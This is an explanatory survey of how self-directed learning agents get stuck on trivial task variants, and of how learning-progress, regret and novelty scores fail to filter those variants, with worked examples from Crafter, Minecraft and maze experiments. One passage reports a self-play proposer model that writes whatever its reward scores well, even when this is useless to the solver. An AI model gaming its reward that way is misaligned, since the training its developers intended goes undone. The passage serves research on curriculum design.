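# Endless trivial variation in curiosity-driven agents, and the filters used against it

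## What trivial variation is, and how agents choose their own tasks

Some AI agents choose their own training tasks instead of working through a list that a person wrote. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an agent can get stuck endlessly rearranging silverware into slightly different configurations. Each arrangement is new, and the agent can get better at producing it. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) adds the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. Tasks like these are trivial variants. They count as new under whatever score the agent uses to pick tasks, but they add almost nothing to what it can do or know.

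The problem arises in research on open-ended learning, which aims to build systems that keep inventing and mastering new things indefinitely. In a 2017 essay for O'Reilly, Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros take biological evolution as the model, since it has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years. Programs that imitate evolution usually stop producing anything new quite soon. An agent caught in trivial variation has the opposite problem, because it keeps producing new things after they have stopped being worthwhile.

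### Agents, rewards and tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its environment, which may be a video game or a simulated kitchen, takes an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. One agent can learn many tasks if the task is part of its input. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The agent receives an image of its surroundings and a task such as "collect wood", and gets a reward of 1 when it completes the task. Its success rate on a task is the share of its recent attempts that succeed.

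An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes for itself. Often the agent predicts what it will observe next and its reward is the size of its error, so it seeks out surprises. A source of pure randomness never stops being surprising, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) recounts how the field responded by rewarding learning progress, the rate at which the error falls. For an agent that practises tasks, learning progress is the recent change in its success rate. Older intrinsic rewards are given for single actions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts agents that receive such rewards with "autotelic" agents, which set themselves whole goals. Trivial variation is easiest to see in autotelic agents.

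Many recent systems of this kind rely on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Because it is trained on huge amounts of human writing, a language model can help propose tasks or judge whether a task is worth learning given what the agent can already do. A model used for this judgment is called a model of interestingness. Another tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar items lie close together. A good embedding puts "gather wood" near "collect wood", so the distance between embeddings gives an estimate of how much a new task differs from the old ones, and it takes little computation.

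### The task-selection loop

Systems that choose their own tasks differ a good deal in detail, but most of them run some version of this loop:

1. A source proposes candidate tasks. It may be a fixed list, a random generator or a language model.
2. A scoring rule gives each candidate $i$ a weight $w_i$, for example its learning progress or its distance from earlier tasks.
3. The system selects tasks to train on, typically drawing task $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$.
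4. The agent trains on the selected tasks.
5. The system measures the agent again and updates the scores.

In Zhang and colleagues' Crafter experiments, the list of tasks is fixed and all tasks start with equal weight. At regular intervals, the system tests the agent on every task and recomputes the weights from its learning progress. A language model's assessment of each task is then used to adjust the weights. Faldor and colleagues use a language model to create tasks instead of choosing them from a list. The model reads a sample from an archive of earlier successes and failures, proposes one new task, and writes the code for the simulated world and its reward. A further check compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the agent trains only on proposals that pass.

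In self-play between language models, one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) attempts them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system, R-Zero, in which the solver answers each problem several times. The proposer earns $\min(a, 1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, or nothing if $a$ falls outside a set range. The reward peaks when half the answers agree, which is taken as a sign that the problem is at the edge of the solver's ability. The proposer learns to write whatever scores well, even if it isn't useful to the solver. Dineen and colleagues report that the proposer settles on a few question templates, and that the solver then learns little from them.

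The loop does not correct itself. Once the agent has mastered "collect 2 wood", step 5 correctly lowers that task's score. But step 1 can then supply "collect 3 wood", which gets its own new score, and after that "collect 4 wood".

Asking a language model to pick the goals does not reliably solve the problem. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a game that 175 people had played earlier. On each turn the player chooses one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed correctly more often than people did when they could choose freely, but their success rates fell sharply in a surprise test on all the potions because they had been relying on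 recipes they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with near-perfect test scores. Because the game has only six goals, it measures plain repetition, and a model that avoids repeating a goal might still choose trivial variants of it.

### Learnable, novel and worthwhile

People often confuse three properties of a task. A task is learnable if practice can raise the agent's success rate. It is novel if it differs from earlier tasks by some measure. It is worthwhile if learning it has a benefit beyond the task itself, either improving performance on other tasks (transfer) or adding to what the agent knows. Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean roughly both novel and worthwhile.

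A task can easily have some of these properties without the others. For an agent that can collect six pieces of wood, "collect 7 wood" is learnable, and novel if a new number counts as novelty, but not worthwhile. Mining a diamond is novel and worthwhile for a beginner but not yet learnable. Going back to a half-mastered tool can be learnable and worthwhile without being novel.

A skill's worth is harder to compute than its learnability or novelty. An agent can estimate learnability from its own success rates and novelty from its archive, but whether a skill is worth having depends largely on tasks the agent has not met. It also depends on the surroundings. Stanley, Lehman and Soros point out that gears on a bicycle are an innovation only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

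Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, put the gap in mathematical terms. They consider a bandit, a set of options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown about the payoffs and $A$ for the option that the agent picks. Their "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A),$$

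the least information about $\theta$ that a choice must carry to earn $\rho$ on average. Suppose there are ten machines, and each pays a fixed amount that could be any real number between 0 and 1. One pull reveals an exact real number, with infinitely many digits, so in the technical sense the agent has gained infinite information. Yet naming the best of ten machines never takes more than $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Everything past that is true, new to the agent and useless to it.

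An agent perfecting its silverware layouts is in much the same position. The bit-equivalent separates useful information from the rest, but it needs a reward function that defines what is useful. An agent that sets its own tasks usually has no reward function covering everything it might later need.

### What a formal definition of open-endedness lets through

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness without mentioning worth. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be tasks, designs or successive versions of an agent. An observer watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error when it has seen everything up to time $t$ and predicts the artifact at a later time $T$. The sequence is novel if, wherever the observer stops watching, there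 is always something harder to predict further on:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer look always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if what it produces is both novel and learnable for that observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a series of aircraft designs. The series is novel and learnable for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse cannot learn from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in it.

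On a weak reading, the two inequalities need only hold for some observer, and trivial variants satisfy them. Let the artifacts be the tasks "collect 1 wood", "collect 2 wood" and so on, and let the observer always guess that future tasks will match the last one it saw. At time $t$ it guesses the number $t$, so its error about time $T$ is $T-t$. For a fixed $t$ this error grows with $T$, and for a fixed $T$ it shrinks as $t$ increases, so both conditions hold and counting wood qualifies as open-ended. It also meets a looser version of learnability from Hughes and colleagues, which requires only that a longer history improve the prediction with high probability.

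A better observer would spot the rule, predict every task perfectly, and find nothing novel. That solves the problem in the wood example, but not when the task includes a little randomness. Suppose an agent pushes a fork along an endless table, each time by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The best possible forecast of the fork's position at time $T$ is its position at time $t$, and the expected squared error of that forecast is $\sigma^2(T-t)$. Both inequalities hold again, even for an ideal forecaster.

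Hughes and colleagues have an answer, because in their definition interestingness depends on the observer's choice of error measure $\ell$. An observer with no use for the exact position of forks can choose an $\ell$ that ignores it, and the sequence is then no longer novel. But they also require the observer to fix $\ell$ in advance, with no knowledge of the system. Somebody therefore has to know beforehand which differences matter, which is most of what the definition was needed for. For AI research, they treat humans as the most important observers and suggest human feedback or language models as practical judges.

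### Three ways to waste training

An agent can waste effort in three ways. It can attempt tasks that are impossible for it, at least for now, such as cooking a five-course meal before it can cut a vegetable. It can focus on random observations, where there is nothing further to learn. It can also work on tasks that are learnable but pointless. The agent improves only in the third case, so a check for improvement catches the first two problems but misses pointless tasks.

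Zhang and colleagues built their Crafter test with 15 tasks that they regard as interesting, 90 pointless ones, and 1,023 impossible ones, on which the agent always fails. An agent that picks tasks at random spends about 91% of its attempts on impossible tasks and just over 1% on interesting ones. Even if a perfect filter removed every impossible task, six in seven of the remaining 105 would be pointless.

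Their main test includes 90 pointless tasks, all of them repeats such as "collect 5 wood" or "make 3 stone pickaxe". Another experiment adds 105 compounds, one for each pair of the 15 interesting tasks, such as "collect wood, then collect stone". A further experiment adds synonyms such as "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood". Language-model self-play can produce a similar kind of variation. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem about chickens and rabbits turning into one about cars and wheels, with new nouns and nearly the same solution.

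None of these forms is pointless in every case. Crafter's harder tasks often require the player to complete an easier one several times, so "collect 2 wood" may be a real step towards a harder task. Making a pickaxe is itself a sort of compound task. The agent in these experiments starts with no knowledge of English, so "gather wood" is an entirely new task to it until it learns otherwise. Whether a variant is trivial depends on the agent as well as the task, so a list of banned phrases can't determine this.

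Trivial variation matters because an agent can spend its limited training time on an unlimited number of variants. Zhang and colleagues also use BabyAI, a simple grid world with four types of instruction, such as "go to" and "pick up". Chains of up to five instructions give 1,364 tasks. Chains of up to ten would give about 1.4 million, with no new types of action. In Crafter, one training run lasts 100 million steps and takes about 33 hours on one graphics processor. If every basic task had a separate version for each count from 1 to 100, and the agent divided its time evenly among all the versions, the basic tasks would get one hundredth of the run.

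## Why rewarding learning progress stops fixation on noise but not on variants

The usual defence against wasted training is to reward an agent for getting better at something. Researchers adopted this method to deal with random noise, and it works well for that purpose. It does not filter out trivial variants, and the usual ways of measuring progress even favour some of them.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

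According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 both rewarding prediction error and remedying the noisy TV problem by rewarding decreases in that error.

The simpler reward stayed popular because it often works. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried it in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. One network turns each observation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$. Another network, $f$, predicts the embedding of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action $a_t$. The reward is the squared error:

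$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

Agents given only this reward outscored a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of the two main embeddings. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. Agents keep moving onward because familiar places become predictable and so earn less reward. They even learn to stay alive, because losing a life sends them back to the start of the game, which they have seen many times.

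Rewarding prediction error causes trouble when practice cannot reduce the error. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents given only this reward never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

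Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels, and the agent measures its surprise as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it had given the channel that appeared. An agent with a perfect model still gets 3 bits of surprise from every channel change, however long it keeps pressing the button. Burda and colleagues point out that the same thing happens without real randomness if the agent's model is too weak to learn a pattern, or if the agent cannot see what causes it.

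One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and how unpredictable that observation is. The agent's reward is the network's squared prediction error minus the predicted noise. This works only once the network estimates the noise well, and until then the agent may still prefer the television.

### Rewarding the fall in error

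Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement avoids having to estimate noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turned it into a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error, $\varepsilon_t$.
2. The agent stores these errors, together with the observations and actions that led to them, in a queue of fixed length.
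3. At regular intervals, the agent retrains the dynamics model on its experience. It also trains an error model, $g$, on the stored errors. Those errors came from the dynamics model as it stood before the update, so $g$ estimates how large an error the previous version would have made.
4. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error:

$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t.$$

When the agent watches a noisy TV, the old and new errors are about equal, so the reward averages roughly zero. While the agent is learning to predict what lies behind a door, the new error is smaller than the old one, so the reward is positive. Once it has learned what is there, the reward returns to zero.

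Hou and colleagues prove that a simpler method, keeping a copy of the old dynamics model and comparing its error directly with the new model's, can give a negative result even while the agent is learning. They also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, a reward based on the expected old error is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information.

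The first test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 steps. With the method that subtracts estimated noise, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for a while they differed between the two kinds.

The next test was a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit and no external reward. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places on average when one wall showed flickering noise, and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. Both were the best results for their condition. Without noise, EDT did best, with 1,276. EDT rewards states far from those the agent has already visited in the same episode. Hou and colleagues report an average of 1,347.6 for their own method,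 Learning Progress Monitoring, over the three conditions, which implies about 1,269 without noise. There is no obvious reason for a method built to ignore noise to do better with a flickering wall than without one, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A test on MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley, shows the method's drawback more clearly. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and feeds the agent random readings.

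| Method | What it rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| IDF | Prediction error on features linked to the agent's own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | A scaled distance between one state and the next | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | Distance from states visited earlier in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
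| Learning Progress Monitoring | Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Four of the six other methods explore more than Learning Progress Monitoring when there is no noise. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring explores the most and its coverage drops the least, but its lead over the ensemble is well within the spread of the five runs. A plausible explanation for its weaker result without noise is that every prediction error is then worth investigating, so a filter has nothing to remove and only adds its own errors.

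The method stops fixation on noise, but its reward doesn't distinguish important knowledge from trivia. In one respect it even favours trivia, because $\varepsilon_t$ is a logarithm and so the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. Cutting the squared error from 1 to 0.1 earns as much as cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001. In a simulated kitchen with no noise to limit the precision of its predictions, an agent could keep earning reward by predicting more and more precisely where a fork will come to rest.

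### Measuring progress on whole tasks

Systems that choose whole tasks apply the same idea to success rates. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on request. They chose tasks by the recent change in the agent's success rate, because a task with a middling success rate may already be fully learned. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect player will succeed only 20% of the time, and a system that picked tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds would keep picking this one.

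This change is hard to measure. Suppose the agent makes $n$ attempts at a task at each of two times, $\Delta t$ apart, and estimates its rate of improvement from the difference. The expected squared error of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,\Delta t^2}+\frac{1}{4}\,\mu''^2\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt and $\mu''$ is the curvature of the true success curve. If the two times are close together, chance swamps the real change and the term with $\sigma^2$ is large. If they are far apart, the estimate is out of date and the term with $\mu''$ is large.

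Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore compare two running averages, one of which reacts more slowly than the other. Zhang and colleagues extended the method for their Crafter experiments. At each evaluation, their version does the following for every task:

1. It measures the agent's success rate $s$ and normalises it with $s_0$, the success rate of a player that acts at random: $s'=(s-s_0)/(1-s_0)$.
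2. It updates a recent average, $p_r \leftarrow 0.1\,s' + 0.9\,p_r$.
3. It smooths the result again to get a more gradual average, $p_g \leftarrow 0.1\,p_r + 0.9\,p_g$.
4. It reweights both averages with the function

$$f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.8\,p+0.1}.$$

5. It takes the absolute difference, $LP=|f(p_r)-f(p_g)|$.

The reweighting function magnifies differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. Its slope is 9 at $p=0$ and 1/9 at $p=1$. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted this because they cared more about raising the success rate on a new task from 0.01% to 5% than on a familiar one from 95% to 99.99%.

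Reweighting also makes the measure react sooner. If an agent goes from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding between one evaluation and the next, the plain gap between the two averages is widest nine or ten evaluations later, but the reweighted gap is widest at the second.

Zhang and colleagues added normalisation by random play, which corrects a bias against tasks that a beginner can do by luck. Suppose random play succeeds 30% of the time and the agent has improved from 30% to 40%. Ignoring the smoothing, this rise scores only 0.063 without normalisation, because $f$ is already fairly flat at 0.3. Normalisation turns it into a rise from 0 to about 0.14, which scores 0.6. In a shorter Crafter experiment of 30 million steps, agents learned more tasks with normalisation than without it.

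The system uses an S-shaped curve to convert the scores into probabilities of choosing each task, so that one or two tasks don't take up all the training. In the Minecraft experiment, the goal was to spend 90% of training on roughly the top fifth of tasks, although the appendix gives this as the top tenth.

When Kanitscheider and colleagues drew tasks at random, the agent learned to get 17 of the 107 items at least 5% of the time. A bonus for collecting any of the items raised this number to 43. The number rose to about 70 when they limited the bonus to items the agent could not yet get reliably, and to 82 when they chose tasks by learning progress. Each figure comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

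Noisy tasks score low on this measure. If success at a task depends on a coin toss, the success rate stays around 0.5 and the score is close to zero. The score stays slightly above zero because it uses the absolute value of changes, so upward and downward fluctuations don't cancel out. With 200 attempts per evaluation, a task stuck at a success rate of 0.1 would score about 0.007 on average from chance alone. The measure doesn't prevent fixation on a steady supply of new tasks.

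### How fresh variants keep winning

Suppose an agent's success rate at making a stone pickaxe has risen from 0.8 to 0.9, so that $p_g=0.8$ and $p_r=0.9$. Its success rate at "collect 7 wood" has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. The scores are

$$f(0.9)-f(0.8)=0.988-0.973\approx0.015,$$

$$f(0.2)-f(0.1)=0.692-0.500\approx0.192.$$

The agent has improved by ten percentage points at both tasks, but the new count of wood scores about 13 times as much as the other. A variant that goes from 0 to 0.1 scores higher still, at 0.5.

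The reweighting rests on the assumption that a task with a low success rate is probably a new kind of task. That is reasonable for a list of 107 different items, but it fails when the list contains "collect 7 wood", which starts with a low success rate only because the agent hasn't practised that exact number. Once the agent has learned it, "collect 8 wood" takes its place. This can go on indefinitely only if three conditions hold.

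Variants can trap an agent for ever only if the supply of them is unlimited. The repeated tasks in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment stop at ten, so an agent could in principle lose some time mastering them all and then move on.

For variants to keep earning reward, the system also has to score each one separately. If tasks that differ only in the amount of wood to collect shared one success rate, their learning progress would drop once the agent could collect wood reliably. Kanitscheider and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, averaging learning progress over clusters of tasks. Zhang and colleagues group tasks by hand in BabyAI, where "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" count as the same task.

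Finally, transfer between variants has to be partial. Let $q$ be the agent's initial success rate on a new variant, after practice on earlier ones. While the agent improves from $q$ to 1, both averages lie between these values, so the variant's score cannot exceed $1-f(q)$.

With full transfer, $q=1$ and this limit is zero. The agent can already do the task, so it makes no progress and the system skips the task. With no transfer, $q=0$ and the limit is 1. The agent then has to learn the task from scratch, so it is a new skill, though possibly a useless one. The agent gets trapped by variants with partial transfer, for which the limit is 0.5 at $q=0.1$, 0.1 at $q=0.5$, and 0.027 at $q=0.8$.

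Even full transfer doesn't protect the agent if the system adds tasks during training and starts both averages at zero, because a task the agent can already do perfectly will then seem to improve. After 20 evaluations, that task would still score about 0.045, three times the score for real improvement in making pickaxes.

Even variants with a limit of 0.1 or less can do substantial harm, because the system ranks tasks against one another. Tasks that the agent has mastered score zero, and so do tasks at which it has never succeeded. If the rest of the list consists of these, a half-familiar variant will be among the top tasks and get most of the training.

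Tasks with zero learning progress may include the most valuable ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle delicate objects and may be nearly ready to peel an egg. Until it peels one successfully, its learning progress on that task is zero, the same as for an impossible task. A variant of a familiar task has an advantage because partial transfer gives the agent some early successes to learn from.

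Kanitscheider and colleagues saw partial transfer reinforce itself in a Minecraft experiment that counted improvements but not declines as learning progress. When the agent got better at finding saplings, the system chose that task more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface, got better at collecting other surface items, and so received more surface tasks. Meanwhile, it forgot how to collect underground items. Only 24 of the 107 items are found on the surface, so the number of items it could collect fell sharply. The system did not detect progress on underground items again for 1,000 to 2,000 training updates.

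The usual measure of learning progress takes the absolute difference so that a skill the agent is losing also scores, and the system goes back to it. The agent learned 82 items and no longer went through cycles of forgetting when both gains and losses counted, compared with at most 79 items when only gains did.

An unlimited supply of fresh variants would weaken this safeguard, because $f$ shrinks declines from high success rates just as it shrinks improvements. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 scores only 0.015. The success rate would have to fall to about 0.3, by which point the agent has lost most of the skill, to score as much as a variant whose success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

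### Is practice on variants useful anyway?

Someone might object that practising variants is fine. People get better at the piano by playing many similar pieces, and an agent that has collected wood in every quantity may understand wood-collecting better than one that has done it once.

Training on one task can help an agent with similar tasks. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to other levels. The training helped a lot on the second level, which has the same daytime colours but different enemies and terrain. On the third level, which is set at night, it helped less with one of the two embeddings and not at all with the other. Practice on daytime levels may help an agent with other daytime levels but with little else.

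In Crafter, an agent that practised variants did worse than one steered away from them, even on a set of tasks made up mostly of variants. Over all 105 achievable tasks, 90 of them variants, learning progress alone gave an average success rate of 0.42. When Zhang and colleagues also cut to a thousandth the weight of tasks that a language model judged boring, the average was 0.56. A likely reason is that an agent working towards a better tool practises collecting wood and stone on the way.

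This is one game and one kind of variant, and all the agents had the same limited training time. The objection would be stronger if the variants covered differences that the agent will face later, such as changes of lighting. Even then, each variant doesn't have to be a separate task. Crafter creates a new landscape for every episode, and BabyAI rearranges its rooms and objects. In both, the agent gets varied practice at one task with one success rate, so the variation doesn't create new tasks for the system to pursue.

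If practice with 3 and 4 pieces of wood taught the agent to collect any number, "collect 5 wood" would start with a success rate near 1 and score almost no learning progress, so the system would move on by itself. When a family of variants keeps producing learning progress, practice on one variant is teaching the agent fairly little about the others. The practice could still help with something outside the family, but success rates on the variants don't measure that.

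### Choosing tasks by regret

Some systems select tasks by regret instead of learning progress. Regret is the gap between how well an agent does and how well the best possible agent would do. If $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the average reward that an agent with behaviour $\pi$ earns on a game level $\theta$, and $\pi^\star_\theta$ is the best behaviour for that level, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^\star_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi).$$

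A program called the teacher picks or creates the levels with the highest regret. Regret is low on easy levels because the agent already does well on them, and on impossible levels because even the best agent fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defends using regret instead of learning progress on the ground that the two have different purposes. Training with this teacher aims to limit the agent's worst shortfall on any level, not to raise its average performance.

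But a large gap doesn't mean that the agent can close it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent can't tell whether the goal is on the left or the right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side, so it can only guess and average 0. An agent that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the regret is 1 and will stay there. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore choose only T-mazes, even while the agent still has a lot to learn about ordinary ones.

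*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits average regret over a set of levels into the agent's shortfall from the best single behaviour for the whole set, and irreducible regret, which remains because no single behaviour can be best on every level. An agent that guesses in T-mazes has a shortfall of 0, so all of its regret is irreducible.

Beukman and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments that measured regret exactly. In one game, the agent must pull the right lever out of 64. The teacher can reveal the answer or hide it, and rewards and penalties are ten times as large when the teacher hides it. The teacher almost always hid it. The agent learned to guess, which works one time in 64, and did badly even when it could see the answer.

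To fix this, Beukman and colleagues train the agent on the levels with the highest regret first, then limit the teacher to levels that the agent can tell apart from those. The agent then always pulled the right lever when it could see the answer. They designed these experiments to show the problem, and acknowledge that it had rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that practical systems measure regret too inaccurately to run into it.

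A system usually doesn't know how well the best agent would do, so it has to estimate this, and inaccurate estimates cause problems of their own. Kanitscheider and colleagues describe a method that subtracts the average result on a task from the best result so far. If the task involves luck, the best result may be a fluke, and the gap will remain after the agent has learned all it can. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approximations also fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes a new one. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still selects levels with an older approximation, positive value loss, which is high when the agent has recently done better than it expected.

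In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford and colleagues suggest scoring levels by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. In a simulated navigation task, it produced more robust agents than the usual approximations of regret. Exact regret did about as well, but only when the researchers removed unsolvable levels beforehand. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts $p(1-p)$ for this reason, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) also presents it as the main alternative to regret. But $p(1-p)$ brings back the problem of the jungle planks. If even a perfect player succeeds only 20% of the time, the task's score stays at $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ forever.

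A form of regret is also used to train language models. *Frontier Learning* (2026) has a model attempt each problem $n$ times. If it succeeds $s$ times, the regret is $1-s/n$, or zero if it never succeeds. Problems that the model always or never solves therefore score zero. But a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right about a quarter of the time, so the question will score about 0.75, higher than a problem the model has learned to solve half the time.

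The scores compare as follows for five tasks, with regret calculated as in *Frontier Learning*:

| Task | Learning progress | Regret | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent never succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, steady at 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Collect 7 wood", up from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| A useful new skill, up from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

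Of the three, only learning progress rejects the coin toss. None of them separates the trivial variant from the useful skill, because all three depend only on the agent's success rate at the task itself.

*TRACED* (2025) combines an estimate of regret with a measure of how training on one task affects performance on others. In maze navigation and two-legged walking, it beat several regret-based methods with half as many training updates. A measure of transfer could in principle distinguish "collect 7 wood" from a useful skill, but the result would depend on which other tasks it included. Practising "collect 7 wood" probably helps with "collect 8 wood", so it would seem very useful in a pool made up mostly of such tasks.

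## Why rewarding novelty produces superficial differences

A novelty score rewards an agent for behaving differently from how it has behaved before, whether or not it succeeds. An exact repeat earns nothing. But a program can only compare descriptions of behaviours, so a change in an unimportant part of the description also earns a reward.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give a full account of novelty search, the best-known method of this kind. It is an evolutionary algorithm: it keeps a population of candidates, here small neural networks that steer a robot, and makes new candidates by altering the ones that score best. Most evolutionary algorithms score candidates by their progress towards a goal. Novelty search scores them as follows:

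1. The program runs each candidate and describes its behaviour by a few numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley use the two coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. It compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$.
3. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from them:

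$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

4. The candidates with the highest novelty produce the next ones.
5. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.

This can work well. In a maze with dead ends close to the goal, selecting the robots that stopped nearest to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39, although it used the goal's location only to check whether a robot had arrived. It succeeded because once robots had stopped in all the easy places, a robot could stop somewhere new only by steering around walls.

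Without such constraints, the score can go badly wrong. Suppose a robot drives along an endless corridor and can also press a switch that opens a door to the rest of the building. The description consists of the place where it stops, in centimetres, and a 1 if it opened the door or a 0 if it didn't. The archive holds four robots that left the door shut and stopped at 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm. With $k=3$, two new candidates score as follows:

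| Candidate | Description | Distances to the nearest three | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 10 cm further along | (40, 0) | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| Opens the door | (20, 1) | 1, 10.05, 10.05 | 7.0 |

The robot that moved slightly further scores almost three times as much as the one that opened the door. Lehman and Stanley square the distances in their maze experiments, which would widen the gap here, with scores of 467 and 68. Once the first candidate is in the archive, a robot that stops at 50 cm scores 20 again, and so does the next one at 60 cm.

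Measuring in metres reverses the ranking, although the robots behave as before. The novelty of stopping further along the corridor falls to 0.2, while opening the door scores about 1.0. But changing the unit only delays the problem. The door has only two states, so after a few robots have opened it, later robots can be new only by stopping somewhere else along the endless corridor.

### Getting lost outside the maze

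Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search without constraints by removing two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive out into empty space. They expected that slight changes of direction would take robots to new places outside the maze without helping them learn to get through it. Novelty search solved this open maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100, so the result doesn't support going back to a fixed goal.

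Novelty search can work even when there are very many possible behaviours. In another experiment, they put the walls back and recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, so each behaviour was described by 400 numbers. Two robots that stopped at the same place by different routes now counted as different. Novelty search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.

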